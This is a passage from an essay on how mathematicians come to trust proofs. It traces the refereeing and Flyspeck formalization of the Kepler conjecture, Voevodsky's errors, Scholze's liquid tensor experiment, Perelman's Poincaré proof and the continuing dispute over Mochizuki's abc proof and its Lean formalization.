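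In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. MacPherson gave Hales the bad news, adding that the referees would not be able to certify it in the future either, because they had "run out of energy". The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the *Annals* issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs at the same time, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine how the authors had guarded against error.

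The 99% figure was a judgement by people who knew the proof well, and nobody had measured how often such judgements are right. An outsider could still reasonably have taken it as good evidence that the conjecture was true. But most mathematicians believed the conjecture before Hales began, and they wanted a proof to remove the remaining doubt.

### Why more referees would not have helped

*A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that the editors of *Discrete & Computational Geometry* blamed the nature of the proof for the referees' failure to certify it. The proof contained a large number of inequalities "having little internal structure", which makes it hard for people to check every step reliably. When a computer has proved an inequality in six variables by splitting its domain into thousands of boxes, there is no underlying idea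 to examine, so the sense for weak points that Thurston described is little help. Confirming one of these inequalities gives little evidence that the next is true, and a single false one could have caused the proof to miss a counterexample.

There was also too much code for the referees to check. Hales had written well over 50,000 lines in several programming languages, and Ferguson had written 137,000 lines of C for his own calculations. A later proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines. Another twelve referees could have read more of Hales and Ferguson's code, but readers miss bugs, and no number of them could have done the arithmetic themselves. Hales and Ferguson had already written separate programs for the inequalities and compared the results, which was a more promising precaution. Such a comparison can reveal a slip in one program, but not a mistaken assumption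 that both authors share.

Some of the referees' difficulty was avoidable. The manuscript ran to about 250 pages across several papers, which read like lab reports and used slightly different notation. MacPherson wondered whether the referees would have reached a definite answer if the manuscript had been clearer. They might have followed the text more easily, but the calculations would have been just as long.

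### Flyspeck

In January 2003, while the paper was still unpublished, Hales launched a project to formalize the proof. He writes that he wanted to bypass the referees. He named the project Flyspeck, expanding the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He estimated at the start that the work would take about 20 person-years, and later estimated that it had. The official account has 22 authors, and the main groups worked in Pittsburgh under Hales, in Munich under Tobias Nipkow, and in Hanoi. They finished in 2014 with about half a million lines of code.

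They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and divided the proof into four parts.

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| The written argument | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | About 15 hours |
| The list of possible graphs, now 18,762 | Isabelle | A few hours |
| The nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours |

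HOL Light carries out every calculation as a formal proof, even the addition of whole numbers, which is why verifying the inequalities took so long. A sceptic no longer has to trust the tens of thousands of lines of code that the referees could not certify, and can rely instead on HOL Light's kernel, which has only a few hundred lines and which specialists have examined closely.

Readers can also check the final statement without knowing the proof. For every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds the centres of at most πr³/√18 + cr² balls. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for balls near the boundary and tends to zero as the container grows.

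The connection between the two systems is less secure. The team proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs is complete, but the HOL Light part assumes this result, and someone translated the statement between the systems by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. It involves only rote copying of definitions, so someone who knows both systems can check it without knowing anything about packings.

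*Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) announced the paper's publication that year in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*. This time an anonymous referee could run the whole verification. Josef Urban, a member of the team, also repeated it independently on other machines.

### What the formalization found

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the original proof, where Hales had assumed that he could treat certain regions as simple polygons without losing any cases, but his argument for this was incomplete. The three-year seminar did not catch the gap, and it was published. Hales noticed it while preparing a more detailed text for formalization, and the repair took up about thirteen pages of the 2009 paper. The referees had worried most about the computer code, but the largest known gap was in the written part of the proof, where more readers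 might have found it.

Nipkow's group found a bug in the code that listed the graphs. By luck, the 1998 calculation never reached the faulty lines, so its output was correct. When Hales later changed the definitions, the same bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof.

Flyspeck certified a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales calls himself a revisionist, meaning that he preferred improving a proof to copying it faithfully into a computer. At one stage his expanded text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing space into cells. Hales rebuilt the argument around it, which shortened the text to about 300 pages but required more computation, and he replaced all the original inequalities. The theorem is certain, but nobody has formally checked the 1998 proof, and Hales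 and colleagues say they cannot vouch for its text or code.

### Voevodsky's errors

Hales turned to proof assistants because his referees could not finish checking his proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, found that two of his published papers were wrong after other mathematicians had accepted and used them. In his lecture *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) explained how this had happened.

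He wrote the first of these papers in 1992–93. It supported much of his work on motivic cohomology, which applies ideas from topology to the solutions of polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used its results. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

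The second paper, which he published with Michael Kapranov in 1989, fared worse because its main result was false. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson released an argument that implied this. Voevodsky and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky went on believing the result until autumn 2013. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists in much the same position. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but none of them publicly challenged it. For fifteen years, an outsider who found this published theorem by two respected authors had no easy way to learn that specialists were avoiding it.

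Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. This fits Greiffenhagen's finding that referees take an author's record into account. We cannot infer from two papers how common such errors are, and the first paper did little lasting damage. But others studied and used that paper for years without exposing its bad lemma, and this is the kind of scrutiny De Millo and colleagues relied on.

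By then Voevodsky was working on more complicated mathematics, and he asked himself who would find his mistakes there if people took years to find them in simpler arguments. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant and found none. He recalled that computer checking was almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians, and named Hales and Simpson among the few who persisted with it. He then developed a new foundation for mathematics, better suited to proof assistants. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics using a proof assistant, and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes or convincing others.

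### Scholze's challenge

Peter Scholze, whose perfectoid spaces appeared earlier, had doubts about a proof that was only about a year old. He and Dustin Clausen want to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for studying nearness and continuity, with objects they call condensed sets. For this to work over the real numbers, they need a theorem about liquid vector spaces. The theorem says that certain groups, called Ext groups, are all zero. The first of these groups records the non-obvious ways of building a larger object out of two given ones.

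In *Liquid tensor experiment* (December 2020), Scholze asked for someone to formalize the proof. He thought the theorem was so important to the foundations of the subject that "being 99.9% sure is not enough". He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and believed that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were reading his lecture notes, but all those he knew of had stopped before this proof. If others used the theorem without checking its proof, a mistake might never be found. He had also once produced a proof of another well-known conjecture that satisfied some top mathematicians but turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

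Johan Commelin, who had helped to define perfectoid spaces in Lean, led the work. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he worried that he might spend two years on it only for other mathematicians to say they already knew the theorem, because Scholze had proved it. He therefore asked Scholze to say publicly that the check mattered, and Scholze did so in a post on Buzzard's blog. Commelin's worry shows how much people rely on reputation, since most who heard of the theorem would have trusted it more than Scholze himself did.

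Commelin's team had checked the part that worried Scholze by mid-2021, about half a year after the challenge. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) records that the team finished checking the whole theorem on 14 July 2022 and found it correct. It credits Commelin, Adam Topaz and sixteen others, with Scholze answering mathematical questions throughout.

### What a machine check can explain

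When Hales launched Flyspeck, Deligne was among those who disapproved of computer-aided proofs. "I believe in a proof if I understand it," he said. A kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't give anyone that understanding. Verifying the inequalities for the Kepler conjecture took 5,000 processor-hours, and still nobody can give a simple reason why the limit is 74.05%. Mathematicians did gain something they could reuse, because Hales's revised text is shorter and its central inequality has helped to settle two other packing problems. But these gains came from Marchal's idea and years of rewriting, and the calculations are as hard to understand as they were in 1998.

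Scholze's experience is a partial reply. In a second post on Buzzard's blog, in June 2021, he reported learning two things about his proof. One was that it could be simpler. The proof had relied on a construction whose existence depends on a difficult branch of topology. To formalize the argument, Commelin listed the properties of the construction that the proof used, and found that a much more explicit object has them too.

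The other was why the proof works, which Scholze said he had not understood when he issued the challenge. The theorem involves ways of measuring size for which the set of small vectors is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. An example is the set of points (x, y) in the plane with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, because √½ + √½ is about 1.41. Many standard arguments fail without convexity. Scholze's proof had taken an unexpected detour through the integers, and he realised during the formalization that this turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers.

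Scholze also said that he had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and that Lean had helped people work through it. He learned these things because people spent months taking the argument apart and asking him what each piece was for, not because the kernel accepted the finished proof. His case is therefore a good argument for formalizing a proof by hand, but a weaker one for having an AI system do it. When Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard saw almost nothing new in the mathematics.

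## The Poincaré and abc conjectures: two proofs posted online, one accepted

Unlike Peter Scholze, who looked for people to check his theorem on liquid vector spaces, Grigori Perelman and Shinichi Mochizuki posted their proofs online and largely left it to readers to find them. Perelman, a geometer in St Petersburg, posted three short preprints in 2002 and 2003 that proved the Poincaré conjecture, and never sent them to a journal. Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, posted four long preprints in August 2012 and said that they proved the abc conjecture. Other mathematicians had reason to take both men seriously. Perelman had settled a well-known problem in geometry in 1994 with a four-page paper, and even Mochizuki's best-known critics call one of his earlier theorems striking. Specialists certified Perelman's proof in less than four years, but most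 still regard the abc conjecture as open fourteen years after Mochizuki posted his papers.

### What Perelman proved

On the surface of a ball, any loop of string can slide and shrink to a point. On the surface of a doughnut, a loop that goes round the hole cannot. The sphere is the only closed surface (one of finite size with no edge) on which every loop can shrink to a point. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the same is true one dimension higher, for closed three-dimensional manifolds, which look like ordinary space near every point. The sphere's counterpart there is the 3-sphere, the set of points (x, y, z, w) with x² + y² + z² + w² = 1. The Poincaré conjecture is that every closed three-dimensional manifold in which all loops shrink to a point can be bent and stretched into a 3-sphere.

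In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put the Poincaré conjecture on a list of seven problems and offered $1 million for each solution. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that it was the only one of the seven solved in the following 26 years.

Perelman followed a plan that Richard Hamilton had begun in 1982. Hamilton started with any shape for the manifold and let it smooth out according to the equation ∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g), which he called the Ricci flow. Here g is the rule that measures lengths on the manifold, and Ric(g) is a kind of average curvature. Roughly, parts that curve like a sphere shrink and parts that curve like a saddle expand. A round 3-sphere of radius r₀ stays round, and its radius r at time t satisfies r² = r₀² − 4t, so a sphere that starts with radius 2 vanishes at t = 1.

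In other shapes, one part can collapse before the whole becomes round. A dumbbell, for example, has two large ends and a thin neck, and the neck may pinch shut first. Hamilton proposed stopping the flow just before this happens, cutting through the neck, capping the cut ends and restarting the flow. This procedure is known as surgery. If every piece eventually shrinks away as a round sphere, one can reverse the steps and glue the spheres back together at the necks. Joining 3-spheres in this way produces another 3-sphere, so the original manifold was one too.

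Hamilton could not rule out three ways this might fail. The flow might break down somewhere without a neck to cut, need infinitely many surgeries in a finite time, or go on for ever. Perelman dealt with them in turn.

| Preprint | Posted | Pages | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications* | 11 November 2002 | 39 | A short list of the shapes that can form where the flow breaks down |
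| *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds* | 10 March 2003 | 22 | A surgery procedure that needs only finitely many cuts in any finite time |
| *Finite extinction time for the solutions to the Ricci flow on certain three-manifolds* | 17 July 2003 | 7 | A proof that a manifold in which all loops shrink disappears in finite time |

Hamilton had worried most about the cigar, a surface that looks like a long tube closed at one end. If a region of the manifold came to resemble a cigar multiplied by a line, there would be no neck to cut. Perelman found a quantity, which he called an entropy, that never decreases during the flow. From it he deduced that the manifold cannot collapse locally, meaning that a ball of radius r where the curvature is at most 1/r² has volume at least κr³, for some fixed κ greater than zero. Far out along the cigar multiplied by a line, the volume of a large ball grows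 only like r², which is less than κr³ once r is large enough, so this product cannot occur.

This argument takes up only a few pages of the first preprint. Specialists had known for years that they needed such a result, and they could check it without first deciding whether to believe the rest.

### From 68 pages to several hundred

Perelman emailed some colleagues about the first preprint, but its title and abstract don't mention the Poincaré conjecture. The abstract does mention a sketch of a proof of William Thurston's geometrization conjecture, a broader statement that includes Poincaré's. In April 2003 Perelman lectured in the United States, including at MIT and Stony Brook, and answered questions from people who had been studying the work, then went home. He refused the Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Institute's million dollars in 2010.

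His preprints leave out a great deal. Three pairs of mathematicians filled in the steps and published what they wrote.

| Authors | When it appeared | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Kleiner and John Lott | Notes online from June 2003, complete version in May 2006 | 192 pages, or 269 in the journal version of 2008 |
| Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu | June 2006 | 328 pages |
| John Morgan and Gang Tian | July 2006 | 473 pages, or 521 as a book in 2007 |

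Kleiner and Lott, who covered Perelman's first two preprints, wrote about three pages for each page of his. Morgan and Tian, who included the third preprint but left out geometrization, wrote about seven. The de Bruijn factor measures a similar expansion, from informal to formal proof, but all three texts here are informal proofs for trained readers.

Kleiner and Lott found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, but all of these could be repaired with Perelman's own methods. That finding is more useful than a referee's statement that a paper seems correct. To write a complete argument, they had to decide what each terse passage meant and then prove it. Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi found another proof that the flow ends in finite time, so that step no longer depended on Perelman's version.

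The expositions also had problems. Cao and Zhu had to apologise for a passage that matched Kleiner and Lott's notes, and they changed their title after other mathematicians objected that it gave Perelman too little credit. In 2015 Abbas Bahri published a counterexample to an estimate in Morgan and Tian's book, which had been in print for eight years. Morgan and Tian posted a correction, and the theorem was unaffected. Because several written versions were available, a mistake in one put little else at risk.

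An outsider could have followed most of this without knowing any geometry. By the summer of 2006, three groups had each spent years on the proof, published every step they could, and said that it was correct. One of the groups had competed with the others for credit and had much to gain from finding a serious gap.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns the equation a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Its subject is the prime factors of the three numbers. The radical of abc is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime counted once. Take

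2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵,

or 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343. The only primes involved are 2, 3, 23 and 109, so the radical is 2 × 3 × 23 × 109 = 15,042. This is far smaller than c, which is unusual. For 3 + 7 = 10, for example, the radical is 210.

The quality of a triple is log c divided by log of the radical, which is the power of the radical that equals c. In the large example it is 15.677/9.619, or about 1.63, the highest anyone has found. For 3 + 7 = 10 it is about 0.43. The conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in 1985, is that for every ε greater than zero, only finitely many triples have quality above 1 + ε.

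The ε is necessary because infinitely many triples have quality above 1. For any positive integer n, the triple 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ is an example. The middle number is divisible by 8, but its radical includes the factor 2 only once, so that radical is at most (9ⁿ − 1)/4. Including the prime 3, from 9ⁿ, makes the radical of the whole product at most 3(9ⁿ − 1)/4, which is less than 9ⁿ.

A proof of the abc conjecture would have many consequences, including a result close to Fermat's Last Theorem that takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is at least 4 and x, y and z are positive integers with no common factor. Every prime that divides xⁿyⁿzⁿ also divides xyz, which is less than z³, so the radical is less than z³ and the quality is more than n/3. Since n/3 is at least 4/3, the abc conjecture would allow only finitely many such solutions for all these exponents together.

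### What Mochizuki claims to do

Mochizuki calls his method inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The four papers fill about 720 printed pages. They build on his earlier work in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a geometric object one can recover from a certain group of symmetries. He wrote the papers for specialists in that field, many of whom are at RIMS, and he considers this normal practice for research papers.

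Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the strategy. Raising numbers to the power N preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. IUT takes two copies of a number system and joins them by a map like this one, so multiplication matches between the copies but addition does not. Mochizuki then wants to describe both copies inside a common container, accepting some blurring.

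The map changes the size of a number x, measured by its logarithm h, to Nh. If he can use the container to show that the size has changed by no more than some error e, then Nh ≤ h + e, and so h ≤ e/(N − 1). This would give him the kind of upper bound on h that abc requires. The error must be small, because if e is as large as (N − 1)h, the inequality holds whatever h is and gives no bound.

In the actual papers, h belongs to an elliptic curve of the kind that Gerhard Frey attached to solutions of Fermat's equation. The bound comes from an inequality in the third paper, Corollary 3.12, which Mochizuki derives from Theorem 3.11. The dispute is mostly about this derivation.

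### Workshops without a breakthrough

Many number theorists tried to read the papers. In 2015 Oxford hosted a workshop where arithmetic geometers new to IUT presented Mochizuki's earlier papers to one another, and RIMS held another in 2016. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, recalls the Oxford meeting as enlightening but not a breakthrough. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by short proofs that refer the reader back to those definitions, and adds that Mochizuki refused to travel abroad to explain them.

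By 2018, between 12 and 18 people had studied the proof in depth and thought it correct, according to Slashdot's *titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, which reprints part of a Quanta article. The number theorist Brian Conrad had said that only people close to Mochizuki vouched for the proof, and that he knew of nobody else who would, even off the record. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, said that colleagues were reluctant to call the proof wrong because they could not point to a definite error.

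### The objection to Corollary 3.12

Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry at Frankfurt, spent a week in March 2018 at RIMS with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, a ten-page report dated July 2018, Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not save the strategy.

One can see the heart of their objection with a little arithmetic. Write S for the size of the elliptic curve, suitably scaled, which grows with the powers of the primes dividing a, b and c. Write d for a quantity that depends, roughly, only on which primes they are. To prove abc, Mochizuki needs to bound S in terms of d. He chooses a prime ℓ and works with the values j = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to (ℓ − 1)/2. In simplified form, Corollary 3.12 then reads

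−S ≤ the average over j of (j × d − j² × S).

In practice ℓ is large, but ℓ = 7 is enough to illustrate the point. Then j takes the values 1, 2 and 3. The average of j is 2, and the average of j² is 14/3.

1. With the factors j² in place, the inequality is −S ≤ 2d − (14/3)S. Rearranging gives (11/3)S ≤ 2d, so S is at most 6d/11. This is a real bound.
2. Without the factors j², it is −S ≤ 2d − S. The two copies of S cancel and leave 0 ≤ 2d, which is true of every curve and says nothing about S.

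Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only the second version. His factors j² come from powers of a number q attached to the curve. For j = 2, one copy of the data contains the powers of q⁴ (q⁴, q⁸, q¹² and so on), and the other contains the powers of q (q, q², q³ and so on). The two lists have the same multiplicative structure, since each consists of the powers of one number. Mochizuki joins the copies by matching q⁴ with q, a step he calls the Θ-link.

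To obtain an inequality between real numbers, Mochizuki must then measure both generators on one scale. If he gives matching generators the same size, he loses the factor of 4 (j² for j = 2) and therefore the bound. If he makes q⁴ four times as large as q, the scales disagree, and following the identifications all the way round gives a number four times too large. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the copies of the real line in the argument and found no consistent way to keep j².

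Scholze and Stix raised this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki replied that the diagram does agree after allowing for the blurring. They answered that the blurring would have to be at least of order ℓ² to absorb factors of j², and that this would make the resulting inequality useless. In Mochizuki's own simplified picture, the error e would be too large.

### Mochizuki's reply

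Mochizuki (2018) objected in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* that Scholze and Stix had raised doubts in vague terms without proving any of their negative claims. He also holds that they treat certain objects as identical when these must stay separate in his theory.

His complaint has some basis. Scholze and Stix say that they made "radical simplifications". They replace one of Mochizuki's central structures with a choice of elliptic curve, and they identify copies that he labels differently. They report that he accepted some of these changes and could not convince them that the others were harmful. They are certain that the problem would remain with all the details restored, but they do not prove it. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, says that he has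 repeatedly asked for such a proof and for further discussions, and that Scholze and Stix have not replied. He adds that they never published their manuscript in a refereed journal, and that many who cite it rely only on their reputation as top mathematicians.

Mochizuki compares the situation to one in which everyone believes that Pythagoras' theorem states x² × y² = z². Refuting that formula would be easy, but it would not affect the real theorem, x² + y² = z². The comparison is partly fair, because refuting a simplified version of a theory does not refute the theory. But a critic of a proof does not have to refute anything. Mochizuki claims that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, and a reader who has found an apparent obstacle can ask him to show where the factors j² survive, much as Nick Katz questioned Wiles.

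### Publication in Kyoto

In April 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, his own institute's journal, had accepted the papers. It published them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but recused himself from the review. In the blog post *Latest on abc*, Peter Woit (2020) called it unheard of for a major journal to publish such an important proof while experts were publicly saying it was flawed. Woit quotes Scholze as saying his judgement had not changed, and Kedlaya as saying opinion in the field had barely changed since 2018.

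Scholze restated the objection in the discussion under that post. He argued that once one treats the powers of q⁴ as an abstract system, one can no longer tell from the system that its generator was q⁴ rather than q. Mochizuki must bring that information back at some point, and Scholze could not find a legitimate way to do so.

Refereeing gave less assurance than usual here because nobody outside the journal knows whether the referees' reports addressed the objection. A detailed public answer from an anonymous referee would have been more useful to other mathematicians than knowing that the paper was accepted.

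### Joshi and Boyd

Kirti Joshi, an arithmetic geometer at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. In a preprint marked as work in progress, Joshi (2024) claimed to complete the proof of abc. IUT compares and averages quantities from many different versions of the arithmetic of the same curve. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki never properly proved that there is more than one such version. He also argues that Scholze and Stix noticed this difficulty but wrongly concluded that there cannot be many. Joshi says his own work supplies these versions.

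Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this. Mochizuki likens Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot and says that Joshi has published nothing in the two fields they draw on. An outsider should give this remark about Joshi's record less weight than a specific mathematical objection. In the comments on his *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), Woit says that every expert he has asked is pessimistic about Joshi's proof. He sees no point in non-experts debating it until someone other than Joshi has gone through the argument, is convinced by it and can explain it.

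In September 2025 James Douglas Boyd, who runs the one-person outlet SciSci Research, published an analysis based on long interviews with Mochizuki. Boyd shares Scholze and Stix's concerns and has grave doubts about the proof, though he says he can add nothing firmer to their case. He compares Mochizuki's use of separate labelled copies to running each half of a faulty program on a different computer so that no error message appears. He hopes others can extract the useful anabelian geometry from IUT and leave the abc proof aside.

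Mochizuki's report of October 2025 is largely a reply to Boyd. He accuses Boyd of betraying his trust and says Boyd had told him the objection was obviously absurd. He also insists that nobody can separate the anabelian geometry from the proof of abc, because they are the same mathematics. If he is right, a flaw in Corollary 3.12 would be harder to isolate from the rest of his work than the gap in Wiles's proof, which left some of Wiles's other results intact.

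### Taking the dispute to Lean

Mochizuki wrote in the same report that computer formalization may be the only technology able to free mathematical truth from social and political pressures. He saw no obstacle to it in principle but expected meaningful results to take several more years. He wrote that the main practical difficulty was that no professional mathematician both understood IUT rigorously and had expertise in Lean.

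Mochizuki's progress report of April 2026 has a slightly different emphasis. He welcomes verification, but says that IUT's logic is simple and that he mainly wants Lean as a means of communication. He describes a vicious circle in which other mathematicians find it inconceivable that abc could follow from such simple logic, so he tells them to study the papers in detail, but they will not spend years on that without some confidence that the theory is correct. He says a program that checks the logic in a fraction of a second could give them that confidence.

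He divides the work into five stages, beginning with the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. He has added a halfway point to this step, called "3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. He reports having skeletal Lean code for the part from 3.11.5 to 3.12 but has not released it. Such a skeleton assumes earlier results and shows what follows from them. Lean can confirm that the part after 3.11.5 is valid, but the code will not reveal any difficulty in reaching 3.11.5. Mochizuki moved one operation from the second part to the first when he reorganised the argument, so mathematicians will need to see both parts.

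A separate group had been working on the same step in private. On 31 March 2026 Fumiharu Kato, who directs a mathematics centre at ZEN University in Japan, announced the LANA project, short for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), preparations began in autumn 2023 and full work in September 2024. The project aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to find out, from a neutral position, whether IUT is correct. The core members are Kato, Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz had led the formalization of Scholze's theorem. Commelin had always said he would attempt IUT only with the help of people who knew it well, and Hoshi provides that help.

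After more than a year of joint study, the team could not get past one point. Topaz said they had approached it from several directions and could now describe it precisely enough to formalize, but did not know whether it was a gap in the proof or a limit of their own understanding. Hoshi said he had spent much of the time explaining how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, but many members still felt that "some insurmountable wall" stood there, which he blamed on his own shortcomings.

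This is probably the best evidence an outsider has. The members wanted to understand the proof, had expert help for more than a year, and got stuck at the step where Scholze and Stix had stopped in 2018. But it only partly supports Scholze and Stix, because Kedlaya said that the supposed contradiction in IUT had come from a miscommunication and that he considered the theory's status unresolved. The two positions are compatible, since a theory can be free of contradictions and still fail to prove its main result.

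The team held a press conference on 17 July 2026 to present an interim report. Kato had said beforehand that it would set out which points the members did and did not understand. The accompanying page, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, still describes verification as a goal. By December 2026 nobody had published a formal proof of abc, and no public development had settled the matter either way. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field considers the conjecture open and that hardly any expert is now willing to discuss it. The RIMS programme for 2027 is meant to introduce more mathematicians to the wider subject, and Mochizuki sits on one of its committees.

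### Can a proof assistant show that someone has no proof?

The mathematician Timothy Chow doubted that Lean would end the dispute soon. In the discussion of Boyd's article on Woit's blog, he argued that a proof assistant can help only one side. If Mochizuki has a correct proof, anyone who understands it and knows Lean can formalize it, and a formal proof of abc would settle the main question even if people still disagreed about labels and copies. But if the proof has a gap that Mochizuki does not acknowledge, he can always blame a failed formalization on Lean or on the people who attempted it. Only a formal disproof of abc would rule out his claim, and hardly anyone expects one, because the conjecture is probably true.

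This reasoning seems right. A single proof would confirm that abc can be proved, but no one can state in Lean that "these 720 pages do not contain the ideas for a proof", because that is a claim about a text and its possible readers. Someone formalizing Wiles's first manuscript would have got stuck at the missing bound and could not have learned from Lean whether his method could still supply it.

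Chow also said that nobody on Mochizuki's side seemed to think formalization was worthwhile. But Mochizuki endorsed it soon afterward, that October, and Hoshi had already been helping the LANA team for a year.

Their involvement also makes Lean more useful against a faulty proof than Chow allowed. Mochizuki and the LANA team would first have to agree on a formal version of Theorem 3.11 and of the inequality in Corollary 3.12, and Lean cannot produce that agreement. If they do agree and the inequality does not follow, someone may be able to construct an example in which the theorem holds and the inequality fails, and Lean could check it. Claude's agents refuted one of their own lemmas with a counterexample like this. Or someone might show that the formal inequality reduces to 0 ≤ d. Either result would rule out this particular route to abc but leave open whether abc is true. Mochizuki could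 still reply that the formal version was not his theory, but that would be awkward after he had approved the definitions.

Chow thought that a formalization attempt costing several million dollars might settle the matter in practice, since people would draw their own conclusions if it failed. Formalization has become cheaper since he wrote. Anthropic had expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years rather than days, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. The comparison is imperfect because IUT lacks an exposition as clear as the one Claude worked from. But as formalization gets cheaper, the continued absence of a formal proof counts more against Mochizuki.

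Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the proof is correct, and a 70% chance that a correct proof would be formalized within three years. If three years pass without a formal proof, the chance that it is correct falls to (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9), or about 3%. The starting figures are invented, but with any others the probability would also fall without reaching zero. This illustrates Chow's point that an outsider can become quite confident that there is no proof, even if no one has shown it.

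### Why one proof passed

By ordinary standards, neither Perelman nor Mochizuki did much to help his readers. Perelman's preprints are terse, and he stopped taking part once he had answered the early questions. Mochizuki has still written far more explanation than Perelman, including long surveys and replies to critics, and he made a week of his time available to Scholze and Stix. So effort alone can't explain why their proofs were received differently.

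Perelman's work was useful before anyone had checked all of it. His result on local collapse solved a recognised problem in a programme that specialists had followed for twenty years. They could confirm that result on its own, which gave them a reason to continue. Readers of IUT had to learn a large new vocabulary before they reached a result they could test against anything familiar. Scholze and Stix say they looked for the place where the argument depends essentially on anabelian geometry and could not find it. Mochizuki points to applications of related ideas within anabelian geometry, but these applications come mostly from people close to him and do not test Corollary 3.12.

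Kleiner, Lott, Morgan and Tian, who were not Perelman's students, could also explain his proof and defend every step without him. Mochizuki cites published surveys of IUT and says that a number of mathematicians, including Emmanuel Lepage in Paris, have verified it. These mathematicians may well be right, but talking to them has persuaded few others outside his circle. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that agreement among many experts adds little evidence if they all depend on the same source. This weakens both the dozen or so endorsements from Mochizuki's circle and the opposition of the larger number of mathematicians who reject IUT because Scholze does.

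The two proofs differed most clearly in how well specific questions about them were answered. When readers asked Perelman about a step, he could explain it, and they could then explain it to someone else. When Scholze and Stix asked about the factors j², they left unconvinced, and eight years later Hoshi could not make an answer clear to a sympathetic team. In the discussion on Woit's blog, a mathematician who signs as DL says that he has pointed out eight or ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. The authors typically thought for a few days that he had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap and spent some months trying to fix it. Because disputes about proofs are usually short, a long one is informative even to people who cannot follow it.

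None of this proves that Mochizuki is wrong, and outsiders could plausibly find out if he is right. Kedlaya has said that if LANA reaches a positive conclusion, he is prepared to use his own "social capital" to bring it to mainstream arithmetic geometers. He is not part of Mochizuki's circle, and his reputation would suffer if he were mistaken. A clear explanation of Corollary 3.12 from someone in his position would be a good reason to reconsider, even before Lean had checked the rest.

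## P versus NP in 2010 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2018: claims rejected within days

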